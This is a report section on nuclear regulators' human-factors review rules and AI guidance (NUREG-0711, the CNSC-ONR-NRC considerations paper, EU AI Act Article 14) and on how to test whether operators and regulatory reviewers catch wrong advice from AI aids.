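### What US reviewers ask for

In the United States, the main guide to reviewing how people will work with a plant's systems is NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). NRC staff use it to assess applications for construction permits, operating licences, design certifications and licence amendments. Applicants can propose other methods. A licensed plant comes under this review only when it applies for an amendment, so many AI tools could enter service without this review.

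The guide divides an applicant's work into twelve elements. Early ones include learning from operating experience and assigning functions to people or machines. Later ones cover staffing, interfaces, procedures and training. Integrated system validation comes near the end. Crews work through simulated events with the finished design to show that people, procedures and equipment together can run the plant safely. NRC staff may watch these trials.

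The NRC expects the scenarios to include:

- failures of sensors, automation and communications
- the loss of alarms, displays or computer-based procedures
- tasks in which people monitor an automatic system that is important to risk
- situations designed to provoke human error, to see whether the crew can recover

It also warns applicants not to rely too heavily on textbook accidents or on scenarios in which they expect only good outcomes. One of its examples of a difficult diagnosis is a steam-generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors have failed.

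None of this explicitly requires a test with an AI that gives wrong advice. An applicant could test the failure of an aid by switching it off, which would show whether the crew can manage without it but not whether they would reject plausible but wrong advice. A reviewer would still have good grounds to ask for a test of the latter, because a wrong diagnosis is a failure of automation and giving one to a crew creates a situation designed to provoke error. The tube rupture would make a good test if the aid read the same failed monitors and named a different fault.

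The guide's training criteria are closer to what an AI aid needs. Under these criteria, operators should learn how and why digital systems can degrade, how to notice it and what to do next. NUREG-0700, the companion guide to control-room interfaces, has sections on automation and degraded equipment. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) updated it in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, adding a section on how displays should work together to support a crew. Reviewers still use NUREG-0700 alongside the 2012 edition of NUREG-0711.

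New designs can also follow Part 53, a separate set of rules that requires applicants for operating licences to explain how they will run and staff the plant and divide functions between people and machines. According to the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), NUREG-0711 suits large water-cooled reactors and could lead to excessive or poorly focused reviews of smaller and simpler ones. The newer guidance therefore lets reviewers concentrate on the features that matter most to safety and leave out some activities. This is reasonable for a reactor that can cool itself without human help, but a reviewer who concludes too early that operators hardly matter might also leave out the test of how they respond when the AI is wrong.

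The NRC examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. It has since started calling AI "super intelligence" on its website, but the finding also covers ordinary tools.

### The NRC staff's study of function allocation

Dickerson and colleagues found more specific gaps when they reviewed whether the NRC's advice on dividing work between people and machines, which rests mainly on a 1983 report, was still adequate. They screened 8,729 publications and kept 123, of which 111 discussed how to keep people involved when automation does much of the work.

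Most of these publications recommend a moderate level of automation, in which the machine acts after a person approves, or acts unless a person intervenes in time. They also favour adjusting the division of work as conditions change, usually under the operator's control. The machine would take over tasks when operators had too much to do and return them when they had too little. The NRC had earlier evaluated its own guidance and found it insufficient for such systems, particularly on what should trigger a change and how operators' roles would shift.

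Agreement among many publications is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 39% of the 123 publications offered descriptive frameworks without measurements. In experiments at the NRC's simulator, students felt more rushed when automation proceeded by default, which suggests that the two moderate levels of automation are not equivalent.

A common recommendation in the review is that machines should perceive and identify, while people decide. With a diagnostic aid, this division protects a plant only if people can also check the identification. If the aid identifies the wrong fault, a supervisor with full authority to choose a procedure will still be choosing among responses to a fault that has not occurred.

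### Three regulators' advice on AI

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, so it imposes no duties on any plant. If one of the three regulators accepts an AI system, the others are not obliged to accept it.

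According to the regulators, operators learn to trust their instruments because these are predictable and their faults are usually easy to spot, for example by comparing two gauges. But when operators cannot see how an AI aid works, they may question every answer or accept all of them. The paper warns that a person who stops monitoring an AI because it usually works is no longer an effective backup.

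Its suggestions include showing how uncertain the AI is, sounding an alarm when the AI's performance is questionable, and training operators to recognise AI failures and take over. It also recommends using simpler software to limit what the AI can output, so that some errors never reach the operator. This is easier for an aid that proposes a valve setting than for one that proposes a diagnosis, because every diagnosis on a list may be correct in some accident.

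The regulators give the example of a decision aid in a control room. They would expect the plant to identify the existing standards that apply, look for gaps and explain how it will manage the remaining risk. They also note that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems. In the paper, they do not ask plants to test crews with deliberately wrong advice, although that would be the most direct way to find out whether people are an effective backup.

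### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the regulators' paper, the European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding and names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override or stop it.

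The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. A nuclear plant's diagnostic aid could qualify, since a component counts if its failure would endanger people, but an assistant that only searches maintenance records probably would not. That entry does not mention chemical works, though an AI system there might be high-risk for another reason, such as being a safety component of regulated machinery. The Act does not cover plants in the United States and Britain, but a supplier that also sells the system in the EU has to comply there.

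These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027. If the later date applies, Article 14 does not yet bind any plant's supplier.

Article 14 does not require suppliers to test how operators respond to wrong advice either. A supplier might try to satisfy the part about automation bias with a warning in the manual and a short course. The flying experiments suggest that telling people to check the advice would not be enough. A supplier that wanted better evidence could measure how often trained operators accept wrong advice.

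### When regulators use AI themselves

Regulators have begun to use AI in their own work. The NRC is using language software to classify event reports and has studied machine learning for planning inspections. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation, argues that this exposes regulators to the same bias as operators, though more slowly.

A licensing review can take years, which gives reviewers time to think. Colleagues check the work, and everyone has to write down their reasons. Stein accepts that these are real advantages. But a reviewer who uses an AI summary every day for two years may gradually stop reading the documents behind it. Colleagues may each assume that somebody else has checked. Written reasons offer little protection if reviewers copy them from the AI. Staff who no longer do the routine work may also lose the skill to notice when the AI is wrong. This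 problem lasts only if the tool is right often enough to be trusted, because the agency would abandon an unreliable one.

Stein proposes five remedies:

- For findings that matter most to safety, a qualified reviewer forms a first opinion without seeing the AI's.
- The AI presents its assumptions, limits and uncertainty prominently.
- Every finding links to the rule, document or fact on which it depends.
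- Staff regularly carry out some reviews without AI.
- A named person takes responsibility for each judgment, and the agency monitors how reviewers use the AI.

The monitoring would include how often reviewers accept, change or dispute the AI's findings, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch in blind tests. The blind tests are the most useful, because a reviewer may change fewer findings after becoming careless or after the AI has improved, and only testing with known errors can distinguish the two. Inserting errors is also safer here than in a control room, because the agency can remove them before it makes a decision.

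Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is limited, because regulators do not yet use AI for reviews on a large scale, and presents the argument as a warning about plausible problems. Most of the supporting evidence concerns doctors, pilots and missile crews, who decide in seconds or minutes. The cited experiments on slower decisions involved risky choices, not the review of long documents. The case for personal responsibility rests on the cockpit studies, in which only pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with fewer errors.

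Blind tests could start to supply the missing evidence, but an agency would need many of them. If reviewers caught 24 of 30 inserted errors in a year, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. A decline to 70% the next year could easily be due to chance, so an agency that ran 30 tests a year might take several years to notice that its reviewers were becoming less careful.
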